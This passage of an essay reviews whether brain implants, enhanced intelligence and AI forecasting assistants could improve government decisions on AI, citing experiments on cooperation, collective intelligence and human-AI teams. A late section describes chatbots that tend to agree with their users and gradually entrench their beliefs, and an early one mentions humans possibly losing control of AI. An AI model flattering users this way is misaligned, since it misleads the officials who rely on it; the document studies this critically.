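Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph is developing a rival technology, but its estimate is generous to electrodes, because each one would have to record more than 800 neurons to reach that figure. Ultrasound might avoid the damage that electrodes cause. Aleph's scanner sends sound through the skull and measures the changes in blood flow that follow when neurons fire. Blood flow responds a second or more after the neurons do, which is a serious handicap for an interface meant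 to be faster than speech.

Merge hopes to get a better signal by adding proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity. Core Memory reports that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain to do this, and that a large enough dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania says the work will probably take many years. Even reading the whole brain would not be enough for Benson-Tilsen's added wiring, which also has to write signals.

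### What an interface would have to do for a public decision

A brain-computer interface could improve government decisions by helping officials understand difficult arguments or hold more of a problem in mind at once, but faster typing would rarely change what they decide. Nobody has tested whether officials make better decisions with an interface than without one. A fair trial would compare officials using an AI model through an implant with officials using the same model through a screen, because most of any benefit might come from the model.

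The same commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggests that the leaders of the United States and China might use BCIs to prove that they were telling the truth about a treaty on AI. If this worked, it would make the treaty easier to verify. But a sincere leader can be misinformed about a secret laboratory, change their mind a year later, or lose office to someone who never accepted the treaty. Each side would also suspect the other of tampering with the device or training its leader to deceive it. Inspectors could find out what a state was actually doing by counting chips in data centres, which would not require leaders to have brain surgery.

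BCIs may also arrive too late. *We have to Upgrade* favours them as a route to safety, but guesses that useful upgrades are about 15 years away and that humans may lose control of AI in about six. One commenter puts the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, arguing that researchers have no plausible model of how to make one.

### Privacy and outside influence

An implant may record more than its user means to communicate. Jiang compares a many-channel BCI to a device that spies on a computer by measuring its side effects. As recording improves, it could reveal fatigue, emotion, what has caught a person's attention, or a word they considered and rejected. For example, an official negotiating a treaty might have instructions to ask for monthly inspections but accept yearly ones. If the other side could see from the recordings which proposals brought relief, it could work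 out that the official would accept yearly inspections.

A small implant in the motor cortex would probably reveal much less than one that covered the whole brain. But the features that would make a BCI useful for thinking would also make it intrusive. Surgery is not always necessary to reveal what someone is thinking. Jiang cites research in which scientists used recordings made from outside the head to reconstruct the meaning of language that people heard or imagined.

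Stored recordings create a further risk, because someone may later decode them with better software. Neuralink now trains its decoders on more than 50,000 hours of participants' neural data, over 9,000 of them from its first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. In one experiment, it moved a decoder from one person to another, left 99 per cent of its settings unchanged, and got better results than with the second person's existing decoder. This decoder only moves a cursor, but if the same held for more revealing signals, a spy with a decoder trained on other people might need only a short recording of an official to adapt it. A government would have to treat the raw recordings as secret and decide whether a court or a parliamentary inquiry could demand them.

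A BCI could influence an official even if it only read brain signals. Jiang notes that predictive software can anticipate a user's words and correct errors before the device produces any output. If the software usually guesses "allow" when the official is hesitating between "allow" and "defer", a tired official may let the guess stand. Users can guard against this by confirming each statement before it leaves the device. Jiang considers this confirmation necessary for a statement to count as the person's own expression, and law and ordinary responsibility depend on knowing who meant what. But checking every sentence takes time, which removes much of the speed advantage that justified the implant.

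Writing signals into the brain would be even riskier. The commenter who proposed the treaty test also warns against letting an advanced AI you don't trust read and write to people's brains. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, Altman has said he might want a "read-only" device and wouldn't have anything sewn to his brain. A read-only device would remove the danger of direct stimulation, but the supplier would still control how the software interpreted the signals.

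The supplier of a brain-computer interface is a problem for an official who regulates AI. Neuralink's engineers have built a prototype that lets a patient think "Hey Neuralink" and give a task to Grok, the AI made by Musk's company xAI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the two companies will collaborate and that OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users of such devices intend. A regulator who used a Neuralink or Merge Labs device might therefore depend on a firm with ties to a company they oversee. They could not put the device away before a meeting, as they could a phone, and if it was an implant, changing supplier might require another operation.

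Officials might also feel unable to refuse. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes an expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. If an interface ever gave its users a clear advantage, an ambitious civil servant might agree to surgery to keep up with colleagues, and ministries might come to expect the surgery without formally requiring it.

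## Whether more able people make better collective decisions

Embryo selection, stimulants and brain implants are meant to make individuals more able, which would improve government only if more able people make better decisions together. Nobody has enhanced the members of a committee and compared its decisions with those of an ordinary one. Researchers have instead studied people whose abilities already differ. This evidence is weaker because people who do well on intelligence tests may also have had better schooling or health, which might explain why they behave differently. It also comes from people within the ordinary range of ability, so we can infer little from it about someone with an IQ of 205.

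### Cooperation in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two states that have promised to limit AI training are in a similar position if each would gain by cheating while the other kept its promise. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had students play the game for money with the payoffs below. Your points come first in each pair.

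| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **You defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 25 points each instead of the 48 they would each get by cooperating. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game, you can expect 192 points (4 × 48) if you always cooperate, but only 125 (50 + 3 × 25) if you defect from the start.

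The students took a Raven test, which measures reasoning with visual patterns. The researchers then put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why, and gave them a new partner for each game. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

Much of this gap came from lapses. After a round in which both players had cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, which is not part of any sensible strategy. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Small differences in the lapse rate add up over several rounds. If each player lapses in 2 per cent of rounds, a pair has an 85 per cent chance of getting through four rounds without a lapse. If each lapses in 8 per cent, the chance is 51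 per cent, and one lapse may end cooperation for the rest of the game.

Low scorers also chose worse strategies. The researchers estimated that 44 per cent of low scorers always defected in the last five games, compared with 4 per cent of high scorers. Always defecting earned a low scorer about 29 points a round, while cooperating with partners who cooperated would have earned about 36.

### Why the advantage appears only in some games

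The high scorers were not simply nicer people. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation stayed low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. The next table shows why, giving the total points you can expect from a game against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and against one who always defects.

| Your strategy | Cooperative partner, 75% chance of another round | Defecting partner, 75% | Cooperative partner, 50% | Defecting partner, 50% |
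|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 | 96 | 37 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

In the longer games, cooperating earns more than defecting if more than 16 per cent of potential partners are cooperative; in the shorter games, the threshold is 38 per cent. About 23 per cent of low scorers and 40 per cent of high scorers played cooperative strategies in the shorter games, so the low scorers were right to defect and the high scorers had little to gain from choosing one over the other.

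Proto and colleagues also tried games in which breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 48 points each, and a player who settles for a hare gets 25, so anyone who abandons a successful stag hunt loses points at once. High and low scorers cooperated equally well in this game. In another game, the pair had to take turns getting the better outcome. High scorers were somewhat better at establishing turns, but the two groups earned almost the same. Once a pair was alternating, low scorers kept to the arrangement about as reliably as high scorers. The large differences appeared only in games where players had to give up a gain now to avoid a bigger loss later.

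An agreement to limit AI training has that structure, so more able negotiators might be better at sustaining one, but their advantage depends on the payoffs. If one state could gain a decisive lead by cheating once, the 50 points for defecting alone might become 150. Cheating from the start would then earn 225 points (150 + 3 × 25), compared with 192 for cooperating, and a more able government would only realize this sooner. The students also saw their partner's choice after every round, while a government may not know for years whether another state is training a forbidden model.

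Personality mattered less than intelligence in the long run. Agreeable people, who tend to be trusting and altruistic, cooperated about 10 percentage points more at first, but the difference mostly disappeared with experience. Conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were cautious and cooperating risked betrayal. A kind temperament may therefore not keep a group cooperating if its members have reasons to defect. This is a small concern for the proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares, who would rely on choosing visibly altruistic people for enhancement.

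### Mixed groups and visible differences

Real institutions rarely sort people by intelligence, and an enhancement programme would probably reach only some of their members. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups, using 214 people in Heidelberg. The mixed groups cooperated more overall. In the first 20 games, low scorers earned about 5.6 points a round more in mixed groups than among themselves, while high scorers earned about 2.5 points less. After that, the high scorers' loss was no longer significant, but the low scorers kept their gain.

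The researchers conclude that low scorers learned to cooperate from high scorers. High scorers were quite strict in mixed groups, where they were less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had defected than high scorers in separate groups were. A few enhanced officials might similarly improve a whole committee. But these students had up to 42 games to learn, and states negotiate very few treaties on AI. Cooperation among low scorers playing only each other also rose slowly in this experiment, whereas it stayed near 40 per cent in the first, so the size of the original gap may not be typical.

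In both experiments, the players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, showed some players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 people played, those who knew they had the higher score initially cooperated about 12 percentage points less often than higher scorers who didn't know this. The wider the gap in scores, the less they cooperated. Their partners did not become correspondingly more careful, and earned about 2.3 points less in the opening round of each game.

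Similarly, in the turn-taking game, higher scorers who knew of their advantage insisted more often on the outcome they preferred, and pairs coordinated less. When the researchers made the two outcomes more unequal, this effect disappeared, perhaps because the higher scorers expected their partners to resist.

These results suggest that a country might lose some of the benefit of enhancing its negotiators if everyone knew about it. The enhanced side might trust the other less and try harder to get its own way. But the experiment revealed differences that people already had. Enhancement could cause more resentment, because one side would have acquired its advantage deliberately, or less, if each delegation could obtain the same treatment.

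### Collective intelligence

The members of a cabinet or committee have to combine what they know as well as cooperate with each other. Cui and Yasseri's evidence that combining knowledge well depends little on individual intelligence comes largely from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which is the basis for the idea of general intelligence. The paper's two studies, with 699 people in total, tested whether the same is true of groups.

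In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, explained 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence explains among individuals. Each group then played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* score predicted how well it did, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation for its members' average intelligence was only 0.18, which could have been chance.

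The second study had 152 groups and ended with an architectural design problem. When 63 people worked on this problem alone, the more intelligent ones did better (a correlation of 0.33). Among groups working on it together, members' average intelligence was again not a significant predictor. Combining both studies, Woolley and colleagues found these correlations with *c*:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
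|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Inequality in number of speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means skill at judging what people are feeling from pictures of their eyes. Women scored higher on this test, and that difference accounted for most of the link between *c* and the proportion of women in a group. Only some of the groups wore the badges that counted speaking turns.

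These figures don't prove that social skill matters more than intelligence, though people often cite them as proof. With fewer than 200 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14 or more, so chance could easily explain the gap between 0.15 and 0.26. The link with speaking turns also doesn't show that equal turns make a group cleverer, as one member may take over because the others have run out of ideas.

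*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its three studies of 312 people, members' own IQs accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group intelligence. This disagreement greatly affects how much enhancement could be expected to help groups. In randomly formed groups of three, average IQ has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points (15 / √3), so giving every member 15 more points would raise the group's average by 1.7 standard deviations. Assuming that higher IQ causes higher group intelligence, a correlation of 0.15 between the two implies that group intelligence would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If IQ accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, the correlation is about 0.89 and the rise would be about one and a half standard deviations, or six times as large.

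Combining the studies has not settled the dispute. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) analysed results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate tasks, half the figure for the draughts games. Only four of the studies, covering 366 groups, accounted for members' own intelligence, so individual ability may explain part of this correlation. In a later paper, *High-performing teams*, Rowe and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between members' IQ and the group's performance, but they had only five samples and warned against drawing conclusions.

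These results may be compatible because Bates and Gupta were explaining how well groups do on intelligence tests, while Rowe and colleagues looked at how well they do on other tasks. Able members may help a group a lot in solving puzzles but much less in planning, creating or compromising. *High-performing teams* also describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single group factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles. Performance on less structured tasks depended on several different abilities. Even in Woolley and colleagues' first study, *c* correlated 0.86 with solving visual puzzles but only 0.42 with moral judgement.

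Most of a committee's work is closer to the second kind. A cabinet deciding whether to license AI training has no known correct answer to check its decision against, and its members may disagree about what a good result would be. Researchers also disagree about online groups. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that one factor explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups meeting face to face and 41 per cent among groups communicating only by text. But LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes research that challenged this result.

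Woolley and colleagues thought a group's intelligence would be much easier to raise than an individual's, perhaps with better software for working together. Changing who speaks, or using AI to mediate a disagreement, is cheaper than changing people's brains. But we can't tell from these studies whether it works better, because none of them raised anyone's intelligence or assigned groups to take equal turns.

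### Politicians

Voters and parties already select for ability to some extent. Using Swedish register data, *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that politicians were on average more intelligent and better leaders than the people they represented. A democracy can therefore put able people in office without enhancing anyone. But the finding doesn't show that abler politicians make better collective decisions, since they may use their ability to win elections, defend a bad policy or outmanoeuvre a rival.

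It is harder to show that more able leaders produce better results, because prosperous, well-run towns may attract more able candidates in the first place. A fairer test would compare towns where the more able candidate narrowly won with towns where that candidate narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the towns should be similar in other ways.

Even a clear result would be about choosing a different person rather than enhancing the one already in office. The winning candidates might also be more experienced, better connected or harder-working, and a drug or implant that raised a minister's test score would not supply those qualities.

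### Voters and motivated reasoning

Raising the ability of the whole public might help less than we would expect, because a large electorate already cancels out many individual mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people estimate the cost of a policy, and their estimates are typically wrong by £20 million in random directions. Their average will typically be wrong by only £200,000. Halving everyone's random error would reduce this to £100,000, a negligible improvement. But if they all read the same misleading report and it lowers all their estimates by £5 million, averaging won't correct this. Enhancement would help much more if it made people better at noticing errors they share.

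Greater ability might make some errors worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported that people who were good with numbers divided more along party lines than others did when interpreting politically charged data. They suggested that people use their skill selectively, to reach the conclusion their side prefers.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 100 AI companies with a safety licence, 80 had no serious incident last year and 20 had one. Of 40 companies without a licence, 36 had no incident and 4 had one. The incident rate was higher among licensed companies, at 20 per cent compared with 10 per cent, but at a glance licences seem to work because 80 is much more than 36. A numerate opponent of licensing has a reason to work out the rates, while a numerate supporter may stop at the first impression, or may go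 further and point out that the government probably licensed the riskiest companies first.

The supporter's last point could well be correct, which is one reason such experiments are hard to interpret. People on different sides often have different beliefs before they see the same figures, so someone who doubts a surprising result is not necessarily protecting their party. Later replications have also weakened the finding that numeracy increases the division, so it is no longer good evidence that a cleverer public would be more polarised. Still, there is no good reason to expect greater skill with numbers to make people agree about AI policy, especially when they want different things from it.

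### Where ability would help government

Judging options is the task that individual ability would most plausibly improve. The architectural problem offers modest evidence for this, since more intelligent people did better when they worked on it alone, and much policy analysis begins with one official working on a difficult problem. Ability should help officials notice problems for the same reason, provided that they can see the relevant information, which they can't if a company keeps a dangerous model secret.

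Reaching agreement depends more on interests and trust than on ability. More able negotiators may be better at remembering that cheating now will hurt them later, and at designing a treaty that penalizes it. But if one side would still gain by cheating, or neither side can observe the other, the treaty needs inspections or different incentives before greater ability can help much.

Intelligence doesn't provide the legal powers, money or staff needed to act on a decision, but it may reduce lapses. For example, an inspector may know that every serious breach must lead to a penalty but let one go because the company seems cooperative. This mistake is similar to that of the students who defected after a successful round. A checklist or a second signature might prevent it just as well as greater intelligence, at far less cost.

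Correcting a failed policy requires seeing that it has failed and being willing to admit it. More able officials should be better at seeing the failure, but they may also be better at inventing reasons why the policy would have worked with more time. A minister whose career depends on the policy will want to hear those reasons. Independent auditors and a free opposition have less to lose by saying that it failed.

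## AI assistance for forecasters and other decision-makers

Governments could give officials AI assistants long before any biological method made them more intelligent. Forecasting is a good test of whether these assistants improve judgement, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. It is also part of most policy decisions, since a minister choosing between two rules has to predict the effects of each.

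### A good assistant and a bad one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people forecast better with help from a language model. One of the researchers was Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying superforecasters, the few people whose predictions are consistently much more accurate than other people's.

The final sample was 991 people recruited online. On 21 November 2023 they predicted six figures for the following month, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean and how many roubles a dollar would buy. Everyone had to consult a chatbot at least once, and the researchers randomly decided which of three each person got:

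- The superforecasting assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, with instructions to start from how often similar things had happened before, break the problem into parts and say how uncertain it was.
- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened.
- The control group's chatbot was a much weaker model with instructions to make no forecasts.

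People with the superforecasting assistant made errors 24 per cent smaller than the control group's. People with the biased assistant did just as well, with errors 28 per cent smaller, even though that assistant's own forecasts were worse than the superforecasting assistant's on all six questions. When the researchers asked both assistants directly, the biased one overestimated the number of migrants by 471 per cent and the superforecasting one by 20 per cent.

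Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may help people think, even when the model's own numbers are poor. But much of the result came from one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network. The correct answer was enormous, and many people seem to have entered something closer to the price of a bitcoin. The biased assistant's forecasts were too high on every question, which helped here because its users gave far larger answers than anyone else. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the biased one by 29 per cent. The researchers excluded it after seeing the data, so these figures need confirmation.

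With the bitcoin question left out, the biased assistant's users were still more accurate individually than the control group, but the median of their forecasts was nearly twice as far from the truth as the control group's median. These users probably shared an error that combining their forecasts could not remove. If a department gives all its analysts the same assistant, each analyst might write better memos while their combined estimate gets worse.

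Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell how much either assistant would have helped compared with having none. The control group's chatbot might have distracted its users, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

### From assistant to competitor

The models in that trial are nearly three years old, and newer ones compete with expert forecasters instead of just helping amateurs. Researchers usually compare forecasts of yes-or-no events by their Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

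ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI models with people on this measure. According to Epoch AI, the test's questions come from prediction markets and databases, and nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Those are about the scores someone would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 68 per cent and 72 per cent respectively. The institute expected models to close this gap in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably had.

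Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI models are being compared with superforecasters' predictions from 2024, and that the statistical adjustment this requires becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and would lose business if AI matched them, but the objection is reasonable.

Live tournaments avoid the problem, because everyone answers the same questions over the same period. Metaculus (2026), which runs several, projected in February that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The professionals still won a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, an AI system from the British company Mantic came fourth in autumn 2025, and one from Preseen came third in spring 2026.

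On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, built his system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A ministry could probably build or buy a good forecaster cheaply.

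The cup's result is less conclusive than the headline suggests. Its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Its questions also all resolved within about four months, while a law on AI has to work for years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. However, human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the people who lost were probably working as human-AI pairs.

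Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, which predict how the future would differ if they adopted a policy. These contests mostly leave such forecasts out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts told the author that they expected AI to improve gradually at conditional questions. They thought it was still worse at them than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

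Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments usually halt AI training only after a frightening accident. Further accidents might then be more likely in years with a halt than in years without one, even though each halt made them less likely. A forecaster could correctly report this correlation, and a minister could wrongly conclude that halts cause accidents. To choose a policy, the minister needs to know what the halt itself would change, but nobody can observe the same year both with and without it. This makes causal forecasts much harder to score than forecasts of the price of oil. Mantic has nevertheless worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

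### Why the pair often does worse than its better member

AI may now forecast about as well as experts, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) recommends pairing the two. When a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, researchers call it human-AI complementarity. Experiments have found it less often than one might expect.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23. A company selling an AI assistant can truthfully quote the first figure, but a government deciding whether to keep a person in the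 process needs the second, because the first doesn't compare the pairs with AI alone.

The average conceals a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
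|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for spotting the AI's mistakes and would have done better to accept all its answers.

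The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations when choosing from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could have been due to chance. An official might therefore benefit more from AI when drafting a regulation than when deciding whether to approve a licence. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although both had been heavily researched.

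The comparison is slightly biased against the pairs, because the researchers chose the better partner after seeing the results, and a partner sometimes looks better by luck. Officials have to choose without seeing the results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that we can tell only after the event whether a pair has outperformed its members. The experiments also predate most of today's language models, but the models' progress since then has probably made it more common for the AI to be the stronger partner, which is the less favourable case for pairs.

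The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows why a weaker partner helps in some cases and not in others. Suppose a person and an AI each forecast two events, and both events happen. If the AI gives them 90 and 50 per cent and the person gives them 50 and 90 per cent, each has an average score of 0.13. A ministry that averages their forecasts gets 70 per cent for both events and a score of 0.09, which is better than either of them. If the AI instead says 90 per cent both times and the person says 50 per cent both times, the averaged forecast is still 70 per cent and scores 0.09, but the AI alone would have scored 0.01.

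The person helped in the first case by being right where the AI was unsure. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a proof by Donahue and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a human-AI pair can't outperform both members if one member does at least as well as the other on every type of case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that a pair outperforms both only while the AI is good enough to help but not yet good enough to replace the person. The more the two rely on the same information, the shorter this period is. An analyst who reads the same news as the AI would soon have nothing to add, but a diplomat who has just spoken privately to the other side might remain useful for much longer.

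Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess as a precedent. People were stronger than computers until about 1994. For the next ten years, a person could still make a decisive difference to a computer's play, and computers have been much stronger since. In forecasting, AI may have only just become as good as superforecasters. If the two make different mistakes, this would be the best time to combine them, but it may not last ten years.

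### When doctors answered first

A common suggestion for preventing overreliance on AI is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical studies of this kind, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis.

Their mathematical argument counts disagreements between the doctor and the AI. Provided that doctors keep any answer the AI agrees with, the pair beats the AI alone only if doctors override more wrong AI answers than right ones. Likewise, the pair beats the doctor alone only if the AI corrects more of the doctor's answers than it makes wrong.

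The table gives the accuracy of the doctors, the AI and the final decision. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often doctors who were wrong accepted a correct AI answer, and how often doctors who were right rejected a wrong one.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Final decision | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
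| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Doctors working with AI did better than either doctors or AI alone in only three of the seven studies, and in those three the doctors were better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better than the doctors and did better alone than with a doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier experiments.

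In the four failures, doctors lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice from the AI. Campagner and colleagues found that doctors in these studies changed their minds only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, but kept their answer 86 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. These counts suggest nearly the opposite of the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

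Committing to an answer first may have contributed to this, because people can become attached to a judgement once they've recorded it. None of the seven studies compared this order with another, so they can't settle the matter. In two of the three successes, on bowel growths and spinal fractures, doctors used a real AI tool and accepted about four out of five of its correct answers. The other five studies used a simulated AI, which doctors may have trusted less. Until someone randomly varies the order, the best reason for officials to answer first is that it leaves a record of what they thought without the AI, so it's possible to check whether their judgement adds anything.

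Handling disagreements better could have improved decisions a great deal. In the knee study, either the doctor or the AI was right in 95 per cent of readings, but the final decision was right in only 77 per cent. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* examines an alternative: a rule that combines the two judgements, giving more weight to the more confident one. A person who is less accurate than the AI could then still contribute, provided that people are more often right when they feel sure.

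### What people are for when the AI is more accurate

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should take part at all if always following the AI would give the best results. In government, those reasons are a large part of the answer. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) propose that people set the goals and limits and approve important decisions, while AI keeps records, checks for inconsistencies and argues against the group's favourite option. Woolley, who led the early experiments on collective intelligence, is a co-author. The paper is a framework for designing teams and doesn't overturn the finding that human–AI pairs tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person.

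Their division of work is easiest to defend for values. Suppose a reliable AI forecasts a 5 per cent chance that releasing a new model will lead to a serious accident. One minister may accept this risk in return for better medicines, and another may not. They can agree on the forecast and still disagree on the decision, and improving the AI's Brier score would not settle who is right. Legitimacy is a separate reason to keep a person in charge. Voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk, and a court can question an official, but an AI can't be held responsible in either of these ways.

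Approval may mean little, however, if the AI has already shaped the choice. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes between carrying out a task and governing it. An official can let AI do nearly all the research and still decide what the question is and what evidence would settle it. That official has more control over the result than one who writes every word of a memo but chooses between options the AI suggested, using standards the AI also supplied.

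Checking for errors is a less dependable role for people, because they can't reliably correct a machine if they can't tell when it is wrong. They are most useful when they have information it lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Similarly, an official may know that a minister is about to resign, or that a company's safety figures are false. A ministry could change the AI's forecast only when an official can name such a fact, and record whether each change improved the forecast.

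It would take many decisions to find out whether overriding an AI helps or harms. In the knee study, doctors overrode the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of them. Even with that many overrides, doctors who were as likely to help as to harm could have got this result through bad luck. Few ministries make 440 comparable decisions about AI, so most would have to learn from large numbers of small forecasts, such as whether a company will meet a deadline.

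### Flattery and loss of skill

Officials may also gradually lose the ability to supervise an assistant, in ways that a single test would not detect. Chatbots tend to agree with their users. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could change people's thinking over repeated conversations. People ask questions that reflect what they already believe, the chatbot answers accordingly, and they ask a narrower question next. Their confidence can grow without new evidence.

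For example, an official who favours licensing might ask an assistant why licences prevent accidents, while a colleague who opposes licensing might ask why licences hold back small firms. Both could receive accurate, well-written answers, but after a month each would be surer of their position and their committee would find it harder to agree. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues add that the effect can reach people who don't use AI, because a confident user may lead others to accept weaker evidence.

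They propose several habits that might help. Before starting, users would decide whether the AI is acting as a tool or an adviser. During the conversation, they would ask for the strongest counterargument and treat repeated rewording of the same question as a sign to stop. Before acting, they would check important claims independently and, when the stakes are high, wait. These precautions are sensible and take little effort, but they are proposals based on a theory. Explanations and confidence ratings did not help in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, which is a reason to test the proposed habits before a government relies on them.

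Loss of skill is harder to assess. Ru summarises a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They also reported spending less of that effort on gathering information and more on checking it. These self-reports don't show that they became worse at thinking. Ru also cites Cash and colleagues (2026), who think regularly handing a task to AI may stop people from learning or keeping that skill, but warn against inferring a general decline in ability.

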